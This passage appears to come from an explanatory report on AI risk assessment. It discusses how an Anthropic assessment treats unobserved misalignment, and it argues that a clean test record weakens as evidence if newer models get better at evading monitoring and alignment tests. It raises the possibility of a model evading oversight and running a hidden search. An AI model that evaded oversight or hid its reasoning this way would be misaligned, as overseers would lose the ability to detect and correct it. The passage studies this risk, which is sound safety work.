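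*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the August assessment treats misalignment that nobody has observed. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because it found none in earlier models that it trained in similar ways. This depends on its claim that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. The reasoning has the same form as the calculation above, with monitoring and alignment tests in place of a probe. If each newer model is better at evading the tests, the same clean record is weaker evidence each time. The rating covers harm as well as likelihood, so it could rise because a model can do more damage, even if the chance that it runs a hidden search has not changed.
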